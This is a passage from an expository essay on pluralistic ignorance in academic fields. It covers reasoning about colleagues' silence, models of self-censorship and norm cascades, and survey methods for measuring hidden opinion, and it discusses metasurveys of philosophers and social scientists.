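The danger is smaller in a classroom, and a confused student cannot be sure that embarrassment keeps his classmates quiet. Grosz says the student should still suspend judgement, because he is confused and silent himself and so knows that silence does not always mean understanding. The student might answer that he is unusually shy. In Miller and McFarland's experiments, people tended to think that fear of embarrassment affected them more than it affected others. Grosz objects that people know a lot about their own fears and little about anyone else's, so they have no good grounds for the comparison. A student could reasonably believe he was unusually shy if a therapist had told him so, but the usual examples contain no such evidence.

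The researcher can learn little from her own case if she has good reason to think she is unusual, but more if she can treat herself as typical. Suppose she has heard the six concerned voices and the 20 unconcerned ones, and is considering two explanations. If everyone speaks at the same rate, about 23 of the 100 are concerned and 17 of them are silent. If the concerned speak at a fifth of the others' rate, 60 are concerned and 54 of them are silent. If she is a random member of the department, she is about three times as likely to be both concerned and silent, as she is, under the second explanation. Starting from even odds, she should give the second explanation a probability of 76 per cent. If she had begun 90 per cent confident in equal rates, she should now give the second explanation only 26 per cent, and her best estimate of the concerned share would be about 33 per cent. Grosz is right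 that her own case should weaken her confidence, but a reasonable person with strong initial assumptions can still greatly underestimate the concerned share.

In *A Logical Model of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2022), Philip Sink argues that arguments for the irrationality of pluralistic ignorance also rely on assumptions about introspection. These arguments suppose that people recognise their own dishonesty while taking everyone else to be honest. Such assumptions can fail in ordinary life. One explanation, which Bjerring and colleagues take from research on student drinking, is that people do not realise how much their own behaviour seems to support the norm. For example, a researcher may remember asking a pointed question in a seminar when the audience heard only a request for clarification. Because she thinks she has voiced her concern, it does not occur to her that other concerned colleagues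 might have been misunderstood in the same way.

This dispute has little bearing on whether the silence lasts. A researcher who follows Grosz's advice and suspends judgement still cannot tell whether she has allies, and she may keep quiet for that reason alone. Grosz does not count her as pluralistically ignorant, because she has no false belief. Survey questions about colleagues' views should therefore include a "don't know" option.

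### What an opinion reveals about the speaker

When someone gives an opinion, listeners also draw conclusions about what kind of person she is. The economist Glenn Loury based a theory of self-censorship on this in 1994, and Stephen Morris, another economist, formally modeled it in 2001.

Suppose that six of the 60 concerned researchers bear a grudge against the field and always speak, while the other 54 are ordinary colleagues. If all 60 speak, 10 per cent of the critics bear a grudge. If half of the ordinary colleagues fall silent, the figure rises to 18 per cent, and if only six of them still speak, it reaches 50 per cent. An audience is therefore right to grow more suspicious of critics as ordinary colleagues fall silent. Each one who drops out exposes those who still speak to more suspicion, which helps to explain why people have thresholds.

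In Morris's model, a well-meaning adviser wants her client to make good decisions and to trust her in future. Some other advisers are biased and tend to recommend the same thing whatever the facts. If her honest recommendation is what a biased adviser would say, she may recommend the opposite to protect her reputation. If she cares enough about later decisions, her advice conveys no information, even though she and her client want the same thing.

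This kind of silence can last even when everybody knows what everybody else thinks. A researcher may know that 59 colleagues share her concern and still stay quiet because she does not want to be mistaken for one of the six with a grudge. Publishing the numbers would help only if it led enough ordinary colleagues to speak. Criticism from someone nobody could suspect of a grudge, such as a researcher who made her name with the method, might help more. The argument applies only where the audience cares about a speaker's motives and has no better way to judge them. A long record of careful work gives colleagues other evidence, so the problem is probably worst for newcomers.

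### Why people defend norms they reject

Some people criticise colleagues for a concern that they themselves share. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) used a computer simulation to study how this could spread among people who decide whether to follow a norm and whether to enforce it on others. A few fanatics supported the norm and the vast majority opposed it. Support could snowball when people saw only their immediate neighbours, but not when everyone was connected to everyone else.

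For example, suppose a department of 100 has four fanatics, and each of the other researchers gives in when at least a quarter of the colleagues she watches are enforcing the norm. If she watches all 99, the fanatics make up about 4 per cent and she ignores them. If she watches only the four people who share her office, a single fanatic among them is enough. Once her whole office gives in and starts enforcing the norm, colleagues elsewhere who watch that office come under pressure too.

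People who go along with a norm may be doing so only for convenience, and others may suspect this. Someone who rebukes a dissenter appears to mean it. Each rebuke therefore convinces onlookers that the norm has sincere supporters and gives them a reason to rebuke dissenters too. Insincere support distorts the evidence more than silence does. If six of the concerned researchers publicly defend the method, six of the 32 voices a listener hears express concern, or 19 per cent, and even an observer who allows for silence will count the concerned defenders as unconcerned.

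Bjerring and colleagues object that the simulated people judge others only by their behaviour and can never suspect them of pretending. Real researchers sometimes do, which should make such cascades rarer than the simulation suggests. The finding about networks is still useful. A field whose members hear mostly from their own laboratory or specialism is more vulnerable than one whose members mix widely, and a conference where people from different groups talk frankly might weaken a norm that each group thinks the others support.

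### Telling each person and telling everyone

Suppose three researchers, Ana, Ben and Carla, are all concerned, and each will sign a critical letter only if the other two do. A pollster tells each of them separately that all three are concerned. Ana now knows that Ben and Carla agree with her, but she does not know whether Ben has heard the same thing. If he still thinks he is alone, he will not sign, so she does not sign either. Ben and Carla reason the same way. The letter gets no signatures, even though all three have accurate beliefs about one another's opinions.

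If the pollster reads out the result at a meeting that all three attend, Ana knows that Ben heard it, and that he knows she did. The result is then common knowledge, which makes it possible for all three to sign with confidence but does not guarantee that they will. If each expects the others to hold back, holding back is still the sensible choice.

An announcement also reaches the people whose disapproval keeps others quiet. A senior professor who dismisses the concern as eccentric learns that 60 colleagues hold it and realises that everyone else in the room has learned this too, so mocking it becomes riskier for her. Confidential emails to the 60 researchers would not have this effect, because she would not see them.

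Hansen (2014) argues in *A Logic-Based Approach to Pluralistic Ignorance* that it is not enough in general for individuals to announce their own views to end pluralistic ignorance. In the department at the start of this section, five researchers have already announced theirs and nobody has followed. Bjerring and colleagues add that just warning people that they might be in a state of pluralistic ignorance need not end it, because a rational person has already considered that possibility and needs strong enough evidence to conclude that it is true of her own group.

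A conditional pledge lets people agree to speak out only if enough others do. An organiser could ask all 100 researchers in confidence to sign a statement that will appear only if at least 36 people sign. Anyone who needs at most 35 others to join them can then sign without risk. All 60 concerned researchers could sign on the first day, without anyone having to go first. Open letters, including those by AI researchers, can achieve something similar by publishing many names at once, though early signatories still take a risk if the organisers do not set a minimum.

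### What happened when researchers corrected the mistake

The correction experiments help show which of these obstacles matter in practice. The clearest success comes from Saudi Arabia. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. Each man said in confidence whether women should be free to work outside the home, and guessed how many others in his session agreed. Nearly nine in ten agreed, but about seven in ten underestimated how many others did.

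The economists then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterwards, each man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives. The difference in employment was small and could have been due to chance.

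Informing the men privately was enough here, probably because a man could sign his wife up without waiting for anyone else to act. He needed to know that his neighbours would tolerate the choice, and the figure he learned came from men much like them. Gavrilets and colleagues predict that accurate information works best where norms are loose, and that making it less risky to speak works better where norms are strict. The success of information in Saudi Arabia appears to go against this, although the choice was private and so carried little risk, unlike criticising a colleague's method in front of an audience.

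Corrections about climate opinion have had much weaker effects. In 2025, the psychologist Sandra Geiger, who is not the Geiger of the 2016 study, and her colleagues published a study of 3,653 adults in eleven countries. People in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Telling them the true share had almost no effect on their willingness to act. Their willingness to express a pro-climate opinion rose by about 0.05 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range that included zero. An effect of that size would raise the number of willing people in 100 from 50 to about 52. The participants learned about strangers across their country, whereas the Saudi men learned about people from their own area. Many of the climate participants may also have had practical reasons for inaction unrelated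 to what others thought.

Campaigns against heavy drinking at American universities have a mixed record. They usually tell students, through posters or personal feedback, that their peers drink less than they think. A 2003 evaluation led by Henry Wechsler compared 37 colleges that ran such campaigns with 61 that did not, and found no fall in drinking at the colleges with campaigns. William DeJong and colleagues later assigned campaigns at random among 18 campuses and found that students at the campaign campuses drank less than students at the others. They repeated the trial at 14 other campuses and found no effect. In 2015, a Cochrane review by David Foxcroft and colleagues of 70 trials of social norms programmes for students judged the benefits too small to matter in practice.

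The Princeton experiment by Schroeder and Prentice had better results, perhaps because its first-year students discussed the misperception face to face. Each of them saw that the others had heard the same information, whereas a student who walks past a poster does not know whether her friends have read or believed it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is right. The Princeton study was also much smaller than the later trials, and small studies with striking results often fail to replicate.

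Geiger and Swim's experiments are the closest to the problem of speaking up. After a correction, people concerned about climate change said they were more willing to discuss it. In both studies, people who thought others disagreed with them expected to seem less competent in a discussion. This expectation helped explain their silence, but expecting to be disliked did not.

If the same is true of researchers, a correction would have to persuade them that voicing the concern will not make them look incompetent. Showing how common the concern is among the general public would do little to ease that fear. Even a figure for the whole field might not help much if colleagues thought the concerned members were the weaker ones. Evidence that the concern is common among people whose judgement the field respects would address the fear more directly.

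## How anonymous surveys can uncover hidden opinion

Correcting a profession's mistaken beliefs about its own opinions requires knowing both how many members hold a view and how many their colleagues think hold it. An anonymous survey can measure both by asking "Do you agree?" and then "What share of your colleagues will agree?" If 60 per cent of an imaginary department agree but members estimate that 25 per cent will, the perception gap is −35 points. Surveys of philosophers have used this design.

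A poll that asks experts only for their own opinions cannot show pluralistic ignorance. If 60 per cent of a department have doubts, the result is the same whether everyone guesses that 25 per cent do, everyone guesses 80 per cent, or everyone knows that doubts are common. Comparing the poll with the public record can show that many doubters are silent, but not why. Commentators are therefore wrong when they conclude, as they sometimes do, that doubters must think they are alone because 60 per cent have doubts in private and only 12 per cent voice them.

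The question about respondents' own views also has to match the question about their colleagues' views. Suppose that in a department of 100, 45 people say they have doubts, 25 say they don't and 30 tick "no opinion". The doubters are 45 per cent of the department but 64 per cent of those with a view, so a guess of 60 per cent is 15 points too high by the first measure and nearly right by the second. Respondents also need to know whether they are predicting what colleagues privately think, what they will tick on the form or what they would say in a seminar. A researcher who realises that her department is hiding its doubts could sensibly answer 60 per cent for private views and 12 per cent for the seminar.

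### When the gap is only guesswork

Many surveys ask respondents to estimate how many of their peers agree with a statement by choosing a range (0–20 per cent, 20–40 and so on), and count each answer as the midpoint of its range. In a hypothetical profession, 82 per cent of members agree with some statement. Half the respondents know this well enough to choose the 80–100 range, which counts as 90. The other half don't know and tick a range at random, so their answers average 50. The overall average is 70, which is 12 points too low, even though the respondents share no false belief.

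When some respondents guess at random how many people hold a view, their answers pull the average estimate towards 50 per cent, which makes common views look underestimated and rare ones overestimated. If only 18 per cent agreed with a statement, a mixture of informed respondents and guessers could give an average estimate of 30. Asking about the opposite statement does not help to distinguish guessing from sincere misperception. People who sincerely believe that 70 per cent agree will say that 30 per cent disagree, and a mixture of informed people and guessers can give the same two averages.

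The average answer can help show whether guesswork alone explains an error. Correct answers mixed with random ones produce an average between the truth and 50, so guesswork alone could not have produced the department's average of 25 when the truth was 60. The spread of answers also helps distinguish guesswork from a shared error. In the 82 per cent example, 60 per cent of respondents end up in the correct range and 10 per cent in each of the other four, whereas a shared error would concentrate answers in one wrong range.

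Survey designers can also ask a neutral question with a similar true answer, such as what percentage of colleagues use a popular program. If respondents underestimate that by 12 points as well, the gap probably has nothing to do with stigma. Designers can identify guesses and unsettled opinions by offering a "don't know" option and repeating the question some weeks later, and a small prize for accuracy discourages guessing.

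Another test is to change the question so that the correct answer must change, and see whether the guesses change too. Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, tried this on an influential 2012 survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. That survey had asked American psychologists what percentage of their colleagues had ever engaged in doubtful practices, such as leaving out studies that did not work. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands what percentage of all hypothesis tests involved each practice, a figure that should be far lower. The students gave estimates very close to the original ones, perhaps because they were expressing a vague sense of how familiar each practice seemed. The group was small and differed from the original respondents, so the result is a reason for caution about such estimates but does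 not prove them unreliable.

### Who answers

Suppose 60 of 150 respondents to a survey of a profession, or 40 per cent, say they are concerned about some risk. If concerned people were three times as likely to answer, the true share is much lower. Dividing the 60 by three corrects for their higher response rate and gives 20 concerned people to 90 others, or about 18 per cent concerned. For example, a profession of 1,100 people, 200 of them concerned, would produce these replies if 30 per cent of the concerned and 10 per cent of the others answered. In general, if s is the concerned share of the replies and concerned people are r times as likely to reply, the true share is s / (s + r(1 − s)).

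If a survey finds that 40 per cent of members are concerned when the true figure is 18 per cent, members who correctly guess 18 per cent would appear to underestimate it by 22 points. The bias can also run the other way. Concerned people may avoid a survey on a subject that could get them into trouble. If they were only a third as likely to reply as other members, a survey result of 40 per cent would mean that 67 per cent were actually concerned.

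Organisers cannot tell from the replies alone which of these happened. Of the 1,100 people in the profession, 950 did not answer, so the concerned share could be anywhere from 5 to 92 per cent. Organisers can narrow this range by raising the response rate. They can also write an invitation that does not reveal the subject, place the question inside a longer survey, or follow up with a random sample of non-respondents and compare their answers with the others. These precautions matter for surveys of AI researchers, who may reply because they are worried about the risk.

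### Anonymity, confidentiality and candour

A survey is anonymous if nobody, including its organisers, can connect an answer with a person, whereas in a confidential survey the organisers could make the connection but promise not to reveal it. Anonymity requires respondents to place less trust in the organisers, but it prevents the organisers from sending reminders only to those who have not replied, or from following the same people over several years. In a small field, a survey that collects no names may still not be fully anonymous, because a respondent's rank, country and specialism may together describe only one person.

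Evidence on whether anonymity makes people more candid is mixed. In an experiment that Anthony Ong and David Weiss reported in 2000, students had a chance to cheat and the experimenters could tell who did. About three quarters of the cheaters admitted it on an anonymous questionnaire, compared with about a quarter on a confidential one. In 2012, Yphtach Lelkes, Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that complete anonymity sometimes made people more willing to report embarrassing things, but also made their answers less accurate. A likely reason is that people take less care when nobody can hold them to what they say. For the paired question, anonymity may therefore improve answers about respondents' own views while adding guesswork to their predictions.

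Long assurances of secrecy can also backfire by suggesting that the subject is dangerous. A short explanation of who will see the data and what they could work out from it is probably safer.

### Hiding the individual answer

Some survey techniques prevent answers from revealing what any individual respondent thinks, even if the data leak. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the best known of these, randomised response, in 1965, but Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few applications of it.

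In the forced-response version, each respondent tosses a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads answers "yes", and anyone who gets tails answers honestly. If 65 of 100 people say yes, the coin accounts for about 50 of them. The other 15 come from the 50 or so people who got tails, so about 30 per cent of the group hold the view. Anyone who said yes can say the coin forced the answer. Only a yes is protected in this way, because it raises the probability that someone holds the view from 30 to 46 per cent, whereas a no rules it out. Designers should therefore have the coin force the answer that people are afraid to give.

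A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. A random half of the respondents see several harmless statements and say how many apply to them, without saying which. The other half see the same statements plus the sensitive one. If the first group's average is 1.5 and the second group's is 1.9, about 40 per cent of respondents hold the sensitive view. The count still reveals the answer of anyone to whom all of the statements apply, or none, so designers include statements that rarely apply to the same person.

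*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, checked both techniques against an official vote count. In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected a state constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before had found 44 per cent planning to oppose it, but 57.6 per cent voted no. The researchers telephoned people listed as having voted in 19 counties where opposition had been unusually strong. The table shows the shares of "no" voters calculated from the raw answers, leaving out people who gave no usable reply.

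| Method | Share voting no | Declined or did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% | 19% |
| List experiment | 44% | About 2% |
| Randomised response | 63% | 13% |
| Official result | 65% | n/a |

More careful estimates by Rosenfeld and colleagues ranked these methods in the same order. Randomised response came close to the official figure even though only about 5 per cent of the people the researchers tried to reach took part, so a low response rate does not always ruin a survey. Asking the same kind of sample directly gave a result that was wrong by 25 points, mostly because people concealed their vote.

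Such a large error is probably atypical, because Rosenfeld and colleagues chose counties where they expected concealment. Their coin toss also forced some respondents to answer "yes", the respectable answer, so anyone who answered "no" revealed their vote. The method still worked, which suggests that respondents may have reacted more to the feeling of privacy than to whether the method actually protected them. Some did not follow the instructions. About 8 per cent answered "no" to a practice question, although every respondent had voted and should have answered "yes".

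Both techniques are also less precise than a direct question. With 150 respondents and a true share of 30 per cent, a direct question that everyone answers honestly has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Forced response has a margin of about 15 points, and needs more than four times as many people to match the direct question. A list experiment with two groups of 75, and answers as varied as those in Mississippi, would have a margin of about 36 points. This makes list experiments useless in a field of a few hundred people, though they are workable in a profession of many thousands, where more people can be surveyed.

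Indirect survey methods may not be worth the extra trouble if respondents already answer fairly honestly. According to a summary by Poliscidata, a political science site, *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that misreporting was often below 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. Some differences are larger. In Nicaraguan figures cited by Zhou (2019), 2.4 per cent of people reported vote buying when asked directly, but indirect methods gave an estimate of 24.3 per cent.

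When a direct question and a list experiment give different figures, researchers usually assume that the higher one is nearer the truth. That is reasonable for bribery, since few people falsely confess to it, but less so for opinions. A concern may be embarrassing in one laboratory and expected in another, so some people hide it and others feign it. These errors could cancel out, so that the two methods agree even though many people misreported their views.

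### Paying people to tell the truth

Prelec published a different solution in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. It uses the paired question to give people a reason to be honest. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, plus a score for their own answer, which is

log (actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)

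An answer therefore scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Honest answers have higher expected scores because people's own views affect what they expect others to think, as in the false consensus example, where the doubters guessed 35 per cent and the other researchers 10. A doubter who knows this pattern expects 35 per cent to express doubt but the average prediction to be only about 19 per cent, because she thinks most colleagues are among the low guessers. She therefore expects to score log(35/19), or about 0.6, if she admits her doubt and log(65/81), or about −0.2, if she denies it. (Prelec's formula uses a geometric average, which changes the figures but not the conclusion.) The same calculation gives a defender of the method a higher expected score for answering honestly. The incentive works even though both groups underestimate the true figure of 60 per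 cent.

The argument assumes that respondents share the same background information, reason in roughly this way and expect others to be honest. In practice almost nobody does the calculation, and people take the organisers' word that honest answers score best. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly with questions about what people recognised, where respondents had less at stake than they would when giving a professional opinion.

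John, Loewenstein and Prelec applied the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that rewards truthful answers, to scientists' conduct. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. For each of ten questionable research practices, respondents said whether they had ever engaged in it, what percentage of other psychologists had, and what percentage of those would admit it. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not pay individuals according to their scores. Instead, they told one group that they would donate to a charity each respondent chose, and that the amount would depend on how truthful the respondent's answers were. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

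For most practices the incentive made little difference. In the control group, 63.4 per cent admitted to not reporting all of a study's measures, compared with 66.5 per cent in the incentive group. The gap was larger for stopping data collection early after getting the desired result (15.6 per cent in the control group and 22.5 per cent in the incentive group) and for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted (27 and 35 per cent). For falsifying data, the difference between 0.6 and 1.7 per cent could be due to chance. The effect tended to be larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, but this pattern was much weaker when the question about falsification was left out. John and colleagues could not tell whether the effect came from the incentive or simply from the request to be truthful.

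They also estimated how common each practice was in three ways: the admission rate itself, respondents' estimates of how many colleagues had done it, and the admission rate divided by the share of offenders whom respondents expected to confess. If 30 per cent admit something and respondents think half of those who did it would say so, the third method gives 60 per cent. The average of the three was 78 per cent for leaving out measures and 9 per cent for falsifying data. Only 1.7 per cent had admitted falsification, so most of that 9 per cent comes from psychologists' guesses about one another. Those guesses are weak evidence of how many commit fraud if a profession can misjudge its own members.

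Fiedler and Schwarz objected that many of the questions were ambiguous. A careful researcher may collect far more measures than any journal would print, and so truthfully admit that she has not reported them all. People may also hesitate to answer "no" ten times in a row. The most serious objection is that asking whether people have "ever" used a practice does not measure how often they use it. Fiedler and Schwarz surveyed 1,138 German psychologists with clearer questions and asked those who admitted a practice how often they had used it. Although 47 per cent had at some time claimed to have predicted an unexpected finding, this had happened in only about 10 per cent of published findings. Across the ten practices, admission rates were about five times as high as the frequency of use.

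The two surveys measure different things. John and colleagues had good reason to ask how many psychologists had ever broken a rule, but readers who took the answer as the share of research that was unsound were mistaken. Surveys of hidden opinion have the same weakness. Nearly everyone in a field may have doubted its standard method at some point, so a question that begins "Have you ever" could make passing doubts look like a hidden majority opinion.

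### The surprisingly popular answer

Asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer can also help to identify the correct answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In its example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect almost everyone to agree. The few who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "Yes" wins the vote but gets a smaller share than predicted, so the method selects "no", which is correct.

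If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 90 per cent of people would say it was, and since it is not, only 60 per cent do. People who know both percentages but are unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict something in between. The actual 60 per cent is below their average prediction, which suggests that Philadelphia is not the capital.

In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48 per cent fewer errors on state capitals but only 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge. For 81 per cent of the general knowledge questions, the average prediction lay between 40 and 60 per cent, which is what widespread guessing would produce. Prelec and colleagues note that random predictions move the rule's result towards the majority answer without pushing it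 in the wrong direction. Guessing therefore does less harm here than when someone uses the gap as evidence of pluralistic ignorance.

A hidden majority is surprisingly popular by definition, so the rule would imply that the method in the imaginary department is unreliable. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the surprise comes from knowledge only some people have. Silence can produce the same surprise without that knowledge. If 30 per cent of a department privately believed in astrology and never mentioned it, their colleagues might guess 5 per cent, and the rule would favour astrology. Nonresponse has a similar effect, since the group keenest to reply will be more common among the answers than expected.

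## Whether scientists and scholars misjudge their colleagues

Few researchers have asked scholars both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. The best evidence comes from surveys of philosophers, social scientists, biomedical scientists and climate experts. Of the three conditions set out earlier, these surveys provide a lot of evidence about shared views and some about shared mistakes, but none tested whether the mistakes caused silence.

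### Philosophers predicting philosophers

In November 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their positions on 30 questions, such as whether God exists and whether there are moral facts. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports that 931 (47 per cent) of the 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading departments completed the survey. Bourget and Chalmers chose departments strong in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities, so the results do not describe philosophers everywhere.

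In a companion "metasurvey", Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to predict what percentage of the same target group would accept or lean towards each position. Respondents therefore knew they were predicting answers to a questionnaire, not what colleagues would say in a seminar. Only 216 members of the target group (11 per cent) took part. Bourget and Chalmers put this down to the greater mental effort required. These volunteers may have been unusually interested in the profession's opinions. Professional philosophers outside the target group also took part, and their predictions were slightly worse.

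Respondents greatly underestimated how many colleagues would give an answer such as "undecided" or "the question is too unclear". Bourget and Chalmers therefore left those answers out and rescaled the rest to add up to 100 per cent. The table gives some of the results. The last column shows how far off the average respondent was, in either direction.

| Position | Share holding it | Average prediction | Average individual error |
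|---|---|---|---|
| One should divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five | 89.9% | 70.5% | 20.8 points |
| Scientific realism (roughly, that successful theories describe the world as it is) | 86.6% | 67.0% | 20.3 points |
| Atheism | 83.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 points |
| There is a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths | 70.6% | 50.0% | 23.2 points |
| Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice | 59.6% | 60.0% | 15.7 points |
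| Empiricism about knowledge | 55.7% | 66.5% | 15.4 points |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 45.7% | 67.7% | 24.4 points |

Across all questions, the average individual error was about 15 points. On Newcomb's problem, the typical respondent was wrong by almost 16 points, but guesses were too high about as often as too low, and the average guess was almost exactly right. On scientific realism, nearly all of the error came from people who guessed too low. An early commentary on PhilPapers, the philosophy website that hosted the surveys, described the group's average as off by 20 per cent or more on many questions. In the rescaled figures, the average is off by that much for only two of the 40 positions that Bourget and Chalmers list.

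Most of the shared errors were in the same direction. On 19 of the 30 questions, philosophers underestimated the lead of the most popular view, so they thought their profession was more divided than it was. On five other questions, the average prediction was within about a point of the truth. On four others, they were wrong about which view was most popular, expecting, for instance, more of their colleagues to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, than deontologists, who judge them by duties and rules.

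Guessing could explain part of this, because it pulls averages towards the middle. If about half the respondents had known the true figure for the trolley problem and the other half had picked numbers at random, the average would have been roughly 70 per cent, as it was. But nearly everyone would have to have guessed at random to produce the result for the analytic–synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by their meaning ("bachelors are unmarried") from those that are true because of how the world is. That is hard to believe, because the dispute over this distinction is one of the best known in the field.

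Guesswork would pull the average predictions towards 50 per cent, so it cannot explain the errors about empiricism and aesthetic value, where the predictions lie further from 50 per cent than the true figures do. Philosophers also slightly overestimated support for physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. These errors suggest that philosophers see their profession as more sceptical and hard-headed than it is. Their picture may be out of date. In 1951, W. V. Quine published a famous attack on the analytic–synthetic distinction, and for decades students learned that he had won. Younger philosophers made better predictions, with a correlation of 0.29 between year of birth and accuracy, which is consistent with people keeping the image of the profession they formed as students. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the correlation is modest.

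Whether any of these errors is pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense depends on how one counts. Among philosophers who took a side, 54 per cent thought aesthetic value was objective, and the average prediction was 32 per cent. But a quarter of the respondents took neither side, so objectivists were only 41 per cent of the whole group. The correspondence theory of truth, on which a statement is true if it fits the facts, had the support of 51 per cent of all respondents and 62 per cent of those who chose one of the three theories on offer. The average prediction was 47 per cent. This is the closest case to a hidden majority in the survey, but an average so close to half does not show that most philosophers guessed below half. The weak sense applies much more clearly, to perhaps a dozen of the 30 questions.

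Bourget and Chalmers also found that philosophers underestimated support for their own views by an average of 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4. This is compatible with the false consensus effect, since the 60 doubters in the imaginary department guessed higher than their colleagues and still underestimated their own side. The same pattern may appear in the survey, where philosophers who accepted the positions that were underestimated most, such as the existence of a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not depend on experience), tended to predict more accurately. Projecting their own opinion perhaps moved their guesses closer to the true figure, which was high.

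Bourget and Chalmers argue for the third condition, silence, but do not test it. They suggest that the received wisdom in a field depends less on what most people believe than on "what most people believe most people believe". Their example is a philosopher who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction and thinks it would strengthen her article, but leaves it out because she assumes that most of her colleagues reject it. The example is plausible, and the survey shows that her assumption would have been wrong, but it does not show that any philosophers leave things out for this reason. Testing this would require comparing what authors leave out of their papers with what they think their readers believe.

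Philosophers can now look up what their colleagues think, which may have reduced the errors since 2009. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on a second survey, from 2020, which put 100 questions to about 2,000 philosophers. Researchers in language processing have used the metasurvey design in their own field, and a later section covers their results.

### A practice that outran its reputation

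Social scientists have changed how they work so quickly that researchers can test whether a profession's image of itself lags behind its practice. Since about 2005, many have begun to post their data or code online. Since about 2013, many have also begun to pre-register their studies, publishing their hypotheses or planned analyses in advance so that they cannot quietly change them later.

Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, surveyed economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists in 2018 and again in 2020. They sampled authors published in leading journals and doctoral students from top North American departments. To keep the response rate up, they paid authors $75 or $100 and students $25 or $40. *Open Science Practices Are on the Rise*, an earlier analysis of the first round, reports that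 the median survey took 15 minutes. Of the 6,114 people the researchers reached, 3,257 (53 per cent) answered at least once.

Overall, 52 per cent of respondents had posted data or code at least once, and 25 per cent had pre-registered a study. Posting data or code was favoured by 88 per cent, and pre-registration by 58 per cent. Respondents also estimated what percentage of researchers in their discipline did each of these things, and adjusted bars on a chart to show how they thought opinion in the discipline was distributed, from "not at all in favor" to "very much in favor". On average they underestimated both use and support. They underestimated use most clearly for posting data or code, and support most clearly for pre-registration. In the first-round analysis, they also greatly overestimated how many colleagues opposed pre-registration.

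Those who answered therefore shared a view and, apparently, an error. Swanson, Christensen and colleagues (2020), who analysed the same project's data, report that 93 per cent of economists had used at least one open science practice by 2017, up from 33 per cent a decade earlier. Most economists appeared to underestimate this trend.

Respondents had some idea of how their disciplines differed. On the first-round index of perceived use, sociologists gave their discipline 0.14, while economists gave theirs 0.27 and political scientists 0.28, and sociologists do use these practices least. Respondents also did not simply project their own habits onto their colleagues. Published authors scored 0.48 on an index of their own use and students scored 0.28, yet both groups gave the same estimate of 0.23 for their discipline. A false consensus effect would have pushed the published authors' estimates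 higher. The two indices cover slightly different practices, so comparing the groups is safer than comparing use with perceived use.

The size of the error is less certain than its direction, partly because, as Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge, their questions about respondents and colleagues did not match. They asked respondents whether they had ever used a practice, but asked them what percentage of colleagues "post" data or "pre-register" studies. If half a discipline has posted data at least once and a quarter does so regularly, a respondent who guesses 25 per cent has answered the question about colleagues correctly. Fiedler and Schwarz found the same confusion between having ever done something and usually doing it in the survey of psychologists' questionable practices.

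The other reason is that the sample came from the top of each discipline, while the question was about the whole discipline. If the sampled elite makes up a tenth of a discipline, and half of the elite and a fifth of everyone else have posted data, the true figure for the discipline is 23 per cent. Respondents who guess 25 per cent would be almost right, but would seem to be wrong by half when compared with the elite's own answers.

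The team dealt better with two other possible problems. To check whether respondents were exaggerating their use of open practices, they searched public websites for the data and study plans of a sample of them. The search confirmed more than 91 per cent of economists' answers and roughly 75 to 80 per cent of psychologists', and the psychologists' mismatches went in both directions. To check whether enthusiasts had been more likely to reply, they also searched for the work of economists who had not replied. In the first round, they found evidence of open practices for 65 per cent of respondents and 55 per cent of non-respondents. Most of that difference disappeared once they accounted for theorists, who have little data to post and were less likely to reply. These searches could not verify attitudes, so the figures for support remain more exposed to both problems than the figures for use.

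The link between misjudging colleagues and failing to act is again inferred. More than twice as many social scientists favoured pre-registration as had ever tried it. Some may have held back because they thought their colleagues were unenthusiastic about it. Others may have had no suitable study, since pre-registration was designed for experiments and many social scientists do not run them. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that badges on published articles could correct researchers' impressions of their colleagues by making open practices more visible. Researchers could separate the two explanations with an experiment in which one group sees the true figures, followed by a count of how many participants pre-register their next study.

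### When everyone else seems to behave worse

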